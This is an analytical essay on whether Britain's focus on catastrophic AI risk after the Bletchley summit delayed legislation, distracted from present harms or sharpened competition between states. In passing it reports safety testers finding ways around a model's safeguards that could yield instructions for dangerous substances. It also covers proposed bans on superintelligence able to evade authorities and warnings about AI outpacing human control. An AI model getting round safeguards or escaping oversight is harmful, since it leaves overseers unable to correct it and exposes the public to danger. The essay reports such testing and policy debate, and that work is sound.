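The framing is more to blame for the quarrel among supporters of regulation. On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak organised by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. They called the summit a missed opportunity and a closed-door event that focused too much on speculative risks and too little on people AI was already harming. Their examples included workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers profiled by postcode.

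The signatories objected to both the subject and the guest list. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill noted criticism of the summit's "narrow cast list" and its focus on doom, but still thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. The focus on catastrophic risk does not explain why a trade unionist had to discuss AI at the British Library instead of at Bletchley, since the government could have invited more unions and civil society groups without changing the subject. Doing so might have removed part of the grievance.

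In her London speech on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris argued for a wider definition of AI safety that included present harms. She described a pensioner who loses his healthcare, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Such harms, she argued, also feel existential to the people who suffer them. But she also called AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons profound threats that demanded global action, and she announced the US AI Safety Institute, which copied Britain's main institution.

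AlgorithmWatch later took a similar position. It accepts that long-term risks deserve attention, but objects to focusing only on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). It also thinks that longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a central moral priority, has weaknesses as a guide to AI's social and political effects, and that longtermists receive a disproportionate share of resources. Governments could answer much of this criticism by funding work on both long-term risks and AI's social and political effects.

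Other critics reject the ranking of risks more firmly. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South, argues that wealthy countries' concern with existential risk encourages investment in the digital economy and aims to minimise future suffering while ignoring present suffering. It cites misinformation in Kenya as an existing danger. It also reports that a House of Lords committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee thought catastrophic risk less likely but impossible to rule out.

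The quarrel also began before 2023. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a complaint from 2016 that misguided fears about AI might divert resources, and say the debate gained prominence after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow’s AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an academic essay on how the public assesses risk, replied to *Nature* and placed the Bletchley summit among several official discussions of the subject, including ones at the White House. Britain gave the two sides a prominent event to argue about, which probably hardened their positions.

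The quarrel also did not make cooperation impossible, at least in California. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by opposing the use of biased algorithms in criminal justice, co-sponsored the state's SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill. Both groups had good reason to care more about present harms, yet they joined a campaign against catastrophic ones less than a year after Bletchley. British campaigners may have been slower to cooperate.

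### Does catastrophe crowd out everything else?

The critics' central factual claim is that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks one version of this claim into two steps: such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. It questions the first step because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, which may itself have prompted the warnings. It questions the second because companies worry about anything that might damage their brands, so more investment does not necessarily mean less attention to present harms. The objection about ChatGPT applies to Britain too, because ChatGPT was released six months before Sunak announced his summit.

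Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment, and the researchers balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

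Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

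Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If worry about catastrophe crowds out other worries, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harm. The table shows the changes in those ratings compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many comparisons in the project.

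| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only statistically significant one. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third study did not reproduce this fall, but its participants were all American, and only the second study included British participants. The evidence against distraction is therefore firmer for the United States than for Britain.

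Across the groups, people thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. This agrees with Adelstein's impression and counts against Sacks's theory that donors manufactured public distrust by talking about doom.

Some sympathisers have overstated these results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

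Her caution is justified, because a participant can rate every danger highly without choosing between them, while a government has to decide which officials to hire, which meetings to hold and which bills to put before Parliament. A minister could care equally about biased hiring software and biological weapons and still have time to deal with only one. Reading five headlines is also very different from living through months of official warnings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open its effects on institutions, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

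Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and support for AI policy, but their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. It does not settle whether language about existential risk makes people more or less willing to support regulation.

There are signs that institutional attention shifted in Britain. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reports that, while preparing for the Bletchley summit, the government dismissed eight experts who had once been expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms. The timing suggests that the government was turning from this kind of scrutiny to frontier safety, although ministers might have dismissed the board anyway. The taskforce's £100 million is a weaker example, because Sunak took that money from the promotion of AI, not from work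 on bias.

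## Did voluntary testing take the place of British legislation?

Britain still had no law on frontier AI in December 2026, three years after the Bletchley summit. Critics blame the focus on catastrophic risk for two reasons. Ministers had described the danger as serious but uncertain and mostly in the future, which made it sound prudent to test models first and legislate later. They had also set up AISI, an institute that could test only what companies agreed to share, so they had a reason not to upset those companies with legal duties.

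Both explanations are plausible, but having voluntary tests and no law doesn't prove that the tests replaced a law. The framing displaced legislation only if ministers would otherwise have been more likely to pass it, and the delay counts as a backfire only if that law would have reduced severe risks.

### The Conservatives' reasons for waiting

In its March 2023 white paper, the government expected to eventually pass a law requiring existing regulators to have "due regard" to its principles. The chair of a Commons committee reminded a government witness of this in a session published by UK Parliament. At that stage, ministers justified the wait by citing the needs of innovation.

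In his October speech, Sunak gave a new reason for the same policy, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The government announced its bills for the coming session in the King's Speech on 7 November, five days after the summit, and did not include an AI bill.

The witness gave the committee a fuller version of Sunak's argument, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The witness said that ministers were "not afraid of legislation" and that every country would eventually have to legislate, but insisted that proper laws required a better understanding of what the technology could do. The next models were also due within six months, while a British law takes about a year. "We did not really have a year", the witness said, so the government had taken "tangible action" that it could take sooner.

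This is close to an admission that testing took the place of law, at least for a time. But it is a poor argument for delay. If a law takes a year, a government that expects to need one should start drafting while the testers work, and nothing about AISI prevented that in the three years that have now passed.

In its February 2024 response to the consultation on its white paper, the government accepted that developers of the most capable systems might eventually need binding duties, but it set no date. According to a transcript by Big Innovation Centre (2024), a speaker presenting the policy to a parliamentary group that month said more definitely that legislation "will be required" at some point, but that the voluntary approach was working. PoliticsHome quoted a supporter who did not want Britain to copy the EU by legislating before it knew what it needed. He would have wanted faster regulation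 if companies defied the regulators or a gap emerged in the regulators' powers.

Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the House of Lords committee that considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated also called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. In May 2024 a Commons committee made the milder proposal that the next government publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, and "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators lacked the powers they needed (Wired-Gov carried its statement). So the uncertainty gave ministers who already preferred to wait a reason for doing so, but did not oblige them to.

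The framing also changed the kind of law that politicians had in mind. In March 2023 the government was considering a duty on regulators. Less than a year later it was considering duties on the developers of the most powerful models, which is much closer to what people worried about catastrophe would want. If the summit had covered all AI harms, ministers might have stayed focused on regulators' powers and Britain might have had an AI law sooner, but that law would probably have done little about severe risks.

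Viscount Camrose, then a minister in the technology department, acknowledged a change of emphasis. He told a parliamentary committee that so much effort had gone into the taskforce and the summit that "a lot of the dialogue coming from us has been about safety". According to UK Parliament's record, he wished the government could talk about safety and innovation with equal emphasis, but he did not mention a neglected bill.

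### Labour's promise and its delay

Labour adopted the narrower target in its 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July. It then told the Commons committee that it agreed AI-specific legislation was necessary and would shortly consult on a law for the few organisations building frontier systems. It also planned to give AISI a statutory basis, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*.

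This promise counts against the claim that the framing displaced legislation. After a year of frontier summits and voluntary testing, the party concluded that the companies involved needed binding rules, and it might never have singled them out without the framing.

The bill did not appear. A&O Shearman's *UK AI policy developments and where next* records that by late 2024 ministers had prioritised two other technology bills, on data and cybersecurity. In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. His junior minister Feryal Clark replied that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The promised law, however, concerned only a handful of companies.

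In a January 2026 debate on superintelligent AI, a minister defended the voluntary arrangement on its merits. According to *Superintelligent AI* (2026), on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings, the minister said that close collaboration with AI companies had allowed AISI to test more than 30 models, and "we think this is the best way to proceed". This is the clearest sign that AISI's success had become an argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary. The critics' point about goodwill depends on ministers having feared that they would lose access if they legislated, which the minister's statement does not show.

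In June a speaker in another debate complained that "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker's examples were benefit claimants, teachers, teenagers, and job seekers whom AI had rejected without their knowledge. Ministers had been telling these people's advocates that it was too soon to legislate. Sunak had made a similar excuse about the dangers of future models, but automated rejections were already happening.

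Several other causes account for much of the delay.

Ministers' own words best support **growth policy** as the explanation for the lack of legislation. Clark's answer about statutory powers began with the economic opportunity. In a December 2025 debate on AI safety, the minister opened the reply with investment, new AI growth zones and wider access to computing power (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Conservative ministers had given growth as their reason in 2023, and Labour ministers would have had the same reason without the Bletchley summit.

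Copyright took up parliamentary time. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' notes, AI and copyright dominated the last stage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, when the Commons and Lords passed it back and forth. The dispute was over the material companies use to train their models, not catastrophic risk. The bill became law in June 2025, so it cannot explain the lack of AI legislation in the year and a half since.

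**Relations with Washington** may explain why Britain delayed legislation, and the timing fits. Trump took office in January 2025, after Labour had promised a law, and within weeks Britain had renamed AISI and refused to sign the Paris statement. A law binding mainly American companies obviously risked friction with the US. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the government's growth policy would also explain the delay.

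A change of prime minister in July 2026 caused further delay. AI at first seemed "largely peripheral" to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to a Financial Times comment quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

The focus on catastrophic risk therefore probably caused closer to a twentieth than a half of the delay under Sunak, since ministers had little wish to legislate anyway. It may have caused more of the delay under Labour, because by then ministers could point to a respected institute when asked why there was no bill.

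### Six weeks without American models

AISI can examine a company's model only if the company agrees. The institute's staff usually do this before release, looking for dangerous abilities, assessing the safeguards and suggesting improvements, which the company may ignore. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said in a written answer in April 2026 that the institute's purpose was to build "an evidence base" for government decisions and help make AI more secure (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

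In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer presses the government on the second weakness. The peer says that AISI found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, including flaws that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, but that Anthropic launched anyway. The peer asks for a power to delay or prevent such launches, and the minister replies that AISI did test the models beforehand. Anthropic may have dealt with the flaws before launch, but AISI could not have made it do so.

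The weakness in access became clear that autumn. In early August, Narayan had told Reuters that it was "really, really unique" for Britain to see frontier models before release, a privilege it shared only with the United States. He would consider a law requiring testing if it proved useful, but did not want to obsess about "the mechanism", according to the ITPro news story *Reports*.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a restricted group of partners without letting AISI test it. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. They had some reason to worry, because in June the American government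 had temporarily restricted exports of two other Anthropic models, which in effect barred foreign users.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to a set of American organisations. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and that its "trusted relationships" still covered models representing the industry's main advances.

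Then Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. AISI's earlier access to Astra is consistent with that policy, because American testers could have tested that model first too. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by 25 September, Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model.

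Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing frontier models again. The interruption had lasted about six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine's account of his speech mentions Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models, but not Mythos 5.1. It also says the Trump administration "blocked" foreign testers, whereas Politico reported only a request. A request was apparently enough, because companies that tested voluntarily in Britain also wanted to stay on good terms with the American government, which could do much more to help or harm them.

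### Whether a British law could have kept the access

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's legal reach. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of a statutory power over model access as a gap. Both points can be right, because a country can regulate what companies sell in its market even when it cannot regulate the laboratories that develop it.

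Parliament could have required companies to let AISI test a frontier model before they offered it to British customers. A company that found testing inconvenient would then have had to cooperate or give up British sales. It might have released its models later in Britain than elsewhere, but British users would not have received untested models. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would have found such a law particularly hard to avoid.

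The same law would have done little about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations, so it had no British sales to lose. If the American government had turned its request into an order, the company would have obeyed the government that could punish it at home. A British law might still have helped with the reported arrangement for later models, in which American testers went first. The companies could not have sold those models in Britain while AISI waited its turn.

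So the lack of a statute did not cause the September dispute, and a statute would have settled only part of it. It would have mattered more in the cases the peer and the committee raised, where AISI had tested a model or a company knew of an incident, but nobody in the British government could require further action.

### What testing contributed to the case for a law

Defenders of Britain's approach argue that voluntary testing was preparation for legislation. The government told a parliamentary committee that it planned to build capability in the public sector, notably through AISI, and then move quickly to regulate where things went wrong (UK Parliament). Regulation has been slow to follow, but building capability did produce expertise that a legislature can use. If a law required "adequate" safety testing, officials would need that expertise to judge whether the tests were adequate.

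The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* sets out how voluntary testing could lead to legislation. It recommends a narrow bill on frontier safety that builds on developers' voluntary commitments and leaves technical details, such as thresholds and test methods, to a competent authority. It would keep AISI separate from the regulator, because enforcing rules would threaten AISI's position as a trusted technical body. If that is right, the need for companies' goodwill is a reason to give enforcement to another body, but it doesn't justify having no enforcement.

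MPs reached much the same conclusion after the incidents of summer 2026. On 13 October the business committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from AISI and government officials. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that companies could not have the freedom to "unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but according to SCL, each used its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met that threshold.

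On 18 November the committee published a report identifying ten gaps in British safeguards. The table covers four of them, along with the question of who would enforce the rules.

| | Practice in 2026 | What the committee wants | What the government has offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By agreement with the company | A legal power | Continued voluntary testing |
| Checks on safety claims | Companies judge themselves, with AISI's advice where they accept it | Independent verification that a regulator can require | Help from AISI, and an international agreement on independent checks |
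| Incident reports | No general duty on AI developers | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses | Possible changes to a cybersecurity bill, and an international agreement |
| Stopping an unsafe model | No dedicated power | Powers to pause training, prohibit release and suspend services | An appeal to companies not to release systems they can't control |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators, each in its own field | A new regulator separate from AISI | Existing regulators |

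The other six gaps concern definitions of unacceptable harm, controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, models that nobody can recall once they are public, liability, and whistleblower protection. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted its evidence to inform the limits that ministers set. It also wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to add the powers that testing lacks.

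The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called in September for a comprehensive AI law, with duties proportionate to each system's risks, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. It started from people's rights, while the business committee started from the behaviour of frontier systems. In 2023 supporters of regulation had quarrelled over which deserved attention. Three years later both committees wanted a bill, so the focus on catastrophic risk had evidently not made such agreement impossible.

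A third proposal went further, seeking to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage Britain's national security because it can neutralise or evade the authorities. Since it would be too late to discover this after building the system, the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors". ControlAI's draft, the *UK ASI Security Bill*, defines several worrying capabilities in detail, including breaking into computer networks and obtaining money without human help.

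More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. On 19 November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was to lead what Davies (2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*) described as the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber.

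### Ministers' reasons in late 2026

Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary". He said the government would consider amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, that any duty to report might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as hospitals or power companies.

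Ministers had already rejected a stronger amendment to the same bill. Some peers wanted the government to be able, as a last resort, to shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened essential services or human life. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere (Mondaq). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers to make rules on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October that the government had not used them.

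On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". He was particularly worried about systems that could build their successors with little or no human involvement, and said AISI had warned him that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to control them (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). He proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, which Britain will chair in 2027. Its members would agree to keep humans in control, have developers disclose risks and incidents, let independent experts check the developers' work, and direct AI towards useful ends. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the recent Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services.

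Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for a bill. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government had emphasised the role of existing regulators, much as the 2023 white paper did.

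Sunak said that Britain should understand the danger before legislating. Burnham's testers have told him that the danger is close, but he still wants to wait, now for agreement with other countries. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that uncertainty held up the law, because when a government changes its reason for a policy but keeps the policy, the original reason probably had little influence.

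The framing may have contributed to the new reason, though. The Bletchley summit encouraged ministers to think of frontier AI as a subject for summits, and of Britain as the country that convenes them. The business committee warned that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027. If a bill then took a year, as the government witness once estimated, Britain would have its law in late 2028, five years after the summit.

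AISI also helped change Burnham's mind. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, thought it took a cyberattack on the welfare department and a letter from the institute's officials to get him "truly exercised" about AI. Testing had therefore given the prime minister a reason to act, though he did not choose legislation.

### Promises that became law elsewhere

Other governments legislated during the same three years, and some of their laws cover things that companies had first promised voluntarily.

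California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is the clearest case. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, which is essentially what companies had promised at Seoul. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Legislators noted in the law's findings that the major developers already published such frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently. The voluntary practice made the duty easier to impose, because most of the companies concerned could not credibly claim that it was impossible to meet. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

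By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents if they offer the models in Europe, wherever they built them. EU governments gave the law their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies made their promises in Seoul, so those promises cannot be its origin. But voluntary practice did supply some of the detail on how to comply. The EU's code of practice, published in 2025 to explain compliance, calls for a safety and security framework much like the ones companies had promised.

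These cases are evidence against a general rule that voluntary promises take the place of law. The companies had made the same promises to everyone, and California still turned them into legal duties. Britain's delay must be due more to British politics, including ministers' preference, stated before the summit, for growth and existing regulators.

However, none of these laws gives officials a routine right to test a model before its release. The European Commission can demand access to a model to investigate it, but does not examine every new model before release. California and New York rely on what developers publish and report. In November 2026, Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing, which would go further if legislators adopted it. MPs who wanted a British bill could copy the duties to publish and report almost word for word, but they would have to write their own provision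 to make AISI's access a legal right.

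## Did the framing sharpen competition between states?

Britain's ambition to lead the world in governing AI may have started a contest between governments to host summits and found institutes. A more serious charge is that Britain's warnings drew attention to AI's power and so encouraged governments to race to build it. The two claims need separate evidence because rivalry over governance can increase the number of people testing models, while a race to build AI reduces the time for testing.

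### Britain's bid to lead

From the start, the British government openly made AI safety part of a pitch for national advantage. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He also wanted to make Britain the best country in the world for technology companies, and he argued that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety".

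Britain's ambition to lead was older than its focus on catastrophe, however. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, Theresa May's government promised in 2017 to "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence", and in 2021 Boris Johnson's technology secretary saw Brexit as a chance to "set the global path for digital regulation". Sunak turned that ambition towards catastrophic risk, but a summit on all AI harms would have served it too.

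Other governments did respond. Harris announced the American institute six days after Sunak announced the British one, and France volunteered to host a summit because Britain had held the first. The Americans may not have wanted to leave the subject to Britain, or they may have copied a good idea. Either way, the two institutes went on to assess new models together.

France used its turn as host to offer something different, mostly for its own commercial reasons, so in that case competition drew some attention away from the safety agenda. There are also signs that Washington came to see leadership in governance as something to keep from other countries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a 2026 post in which Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".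 That September, the White House asked to test new models before AISI did, which may be another sign. But both came more than two years after Bletchley and under a different president.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the global politics of AI, describes AI governance as fragmented, with overlapping institutions and competing agendas. It attributes this to the speed of innovation, the dominance of private companies and diverging security priorities, especially between the United States and China. Competition among Western allies to host meetings matters little by comparison, and it probably produced more testing than it prevented.

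### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition can make AI more dangerous. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

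A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

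*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It improves when skill matters more than risk-taking (a high μ).

The result changes when the teams learn about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts its safety to Δ/*e*, where Δ is its capability lead over the runner-up. This is the highest level at which the runner-up has nothing to gain by undercutting it, so the leader takes more risks when its rival is close behind.

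The table applies the model's formulas with μ set at 2. At that setting, the most capable possible team's advantage over the least capable is twice the advantage a team gains by abandoning all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
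| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two hostile teams racing to build AI are completely safe if they don't know how capable each team is, but face a 42% chance of disaster if they do. Armstrong and colleagues called this result surprising. It doesn't readily apply to Bletchley, where governments shared information about AI, because the model only varies what the teams know about capability. All the teams already know that AI could be disastrous and that the first to build it will win.

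Britain's warnings would have to enter the model in another way. A government that came to see AI as decisive might mind losing more, which raises enmity (*e*), or might join the race, which raises the number of teams (*n*). Doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the danger for two fully informed teams. But a government that had underestimated the chance of disaster would have reason to take more precautions, because a country that builds a system it can't control wins nothing. The signatories at Bletchley heard both that AI was powerful and that it might escape control, and the model can't predict which point would impress them more.

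The result about information applies more directly to AISI. If the institute published tests showing that two rivals were nearly level, each might cut corners on safety. But tests can also show whether a rival is being careful, and the model doesn't include checking or enforcement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest trust-building, joint projects and agreements to escape the race, but they don't derive these suggestions from the model.

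They also acknowledge that their model is simplified, since real teams have only vague information about one another, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust as the race goes on. Lawfare challenges two deeper assumptions, that a race has a finish line and that the leader can keep its advantage. In practice, rivals quickly copy AI research, so a country that rushes ahead may speed up its competitors. If coming second is less harmful than the model assumes, there is also less reason to take risks with safety.

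### How talk of a race can create one

Ó hÉigeartaigh has written for years about the effect of race rhetoric. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that the rhetoric of a race, as well as an actual race, could encourage people to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

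In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh outlined how a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) might emerge. AGI would have to seem imminent, and governments would have to suspect that whoever built it first could gain an unassailable lead. "Beliefs matter", he noted. If one country believes that another is racing, it may speed up and try to hold the other back. The other country then has good reason to believe that it is in a race, even if the first country's belief was false.

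Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They said that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the government was concentrating on getting businesses to adopt AI. Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, although the five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" towards it and several Chinese company heads want to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about China and warns that the United States could provoke it into a race it has not yet joined.

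There is some evidence of the effect on China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, and a Chinese participant told her that the sentence made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it matches the harm that Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted.

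China's response also counts against the view that Bletchley sharpened competition between states. Chinese officials heard the warnings there and signed the declaration. If such warnings persuade governments to race for AGI, China should have made AGI a national priority in the following two years, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that it had not.

### When the race began

Governments were competing over AI long before 2023. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI programmes, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Hogarth, who ran Sunak's taskforce in 2023, had discussed in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* how rapid progress in machine learning could cause instability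 between states.

Companies encouraged talk of competition between states, often because it helped them. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. The Intercept (2019) reported that the defence contractor Palmer Luckey called that year for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race.

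The American chip export controls of October 2022 are the best evidence that worry about dangerous AI can turn into rivalry. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers in 2021 and 2022 first asked how to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general, then focused on the risk that China might misuse it or reach AGI first, and the controls followed. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces the preparatory work to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, so the publication has no obvious motive to exaggerate this connection.

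So the mechanism the critics describe probably did operate, but in Washington and a year before Bletchley. ChatGPT, released a month after the controls, made Biden's officials more worried that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently. They would have had these worries whatever Sunak had said at the Bletchley summit.

Some calls to race did come later. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. By then American policymakers could read much more direct arguments for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and Amodei proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. Both men also took the dangers of AI seriously,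 so policymakers in Washington could get the combination of alarm and ambition that critics attribute to Bletchley from people who knew the technology much better than Sunak did.

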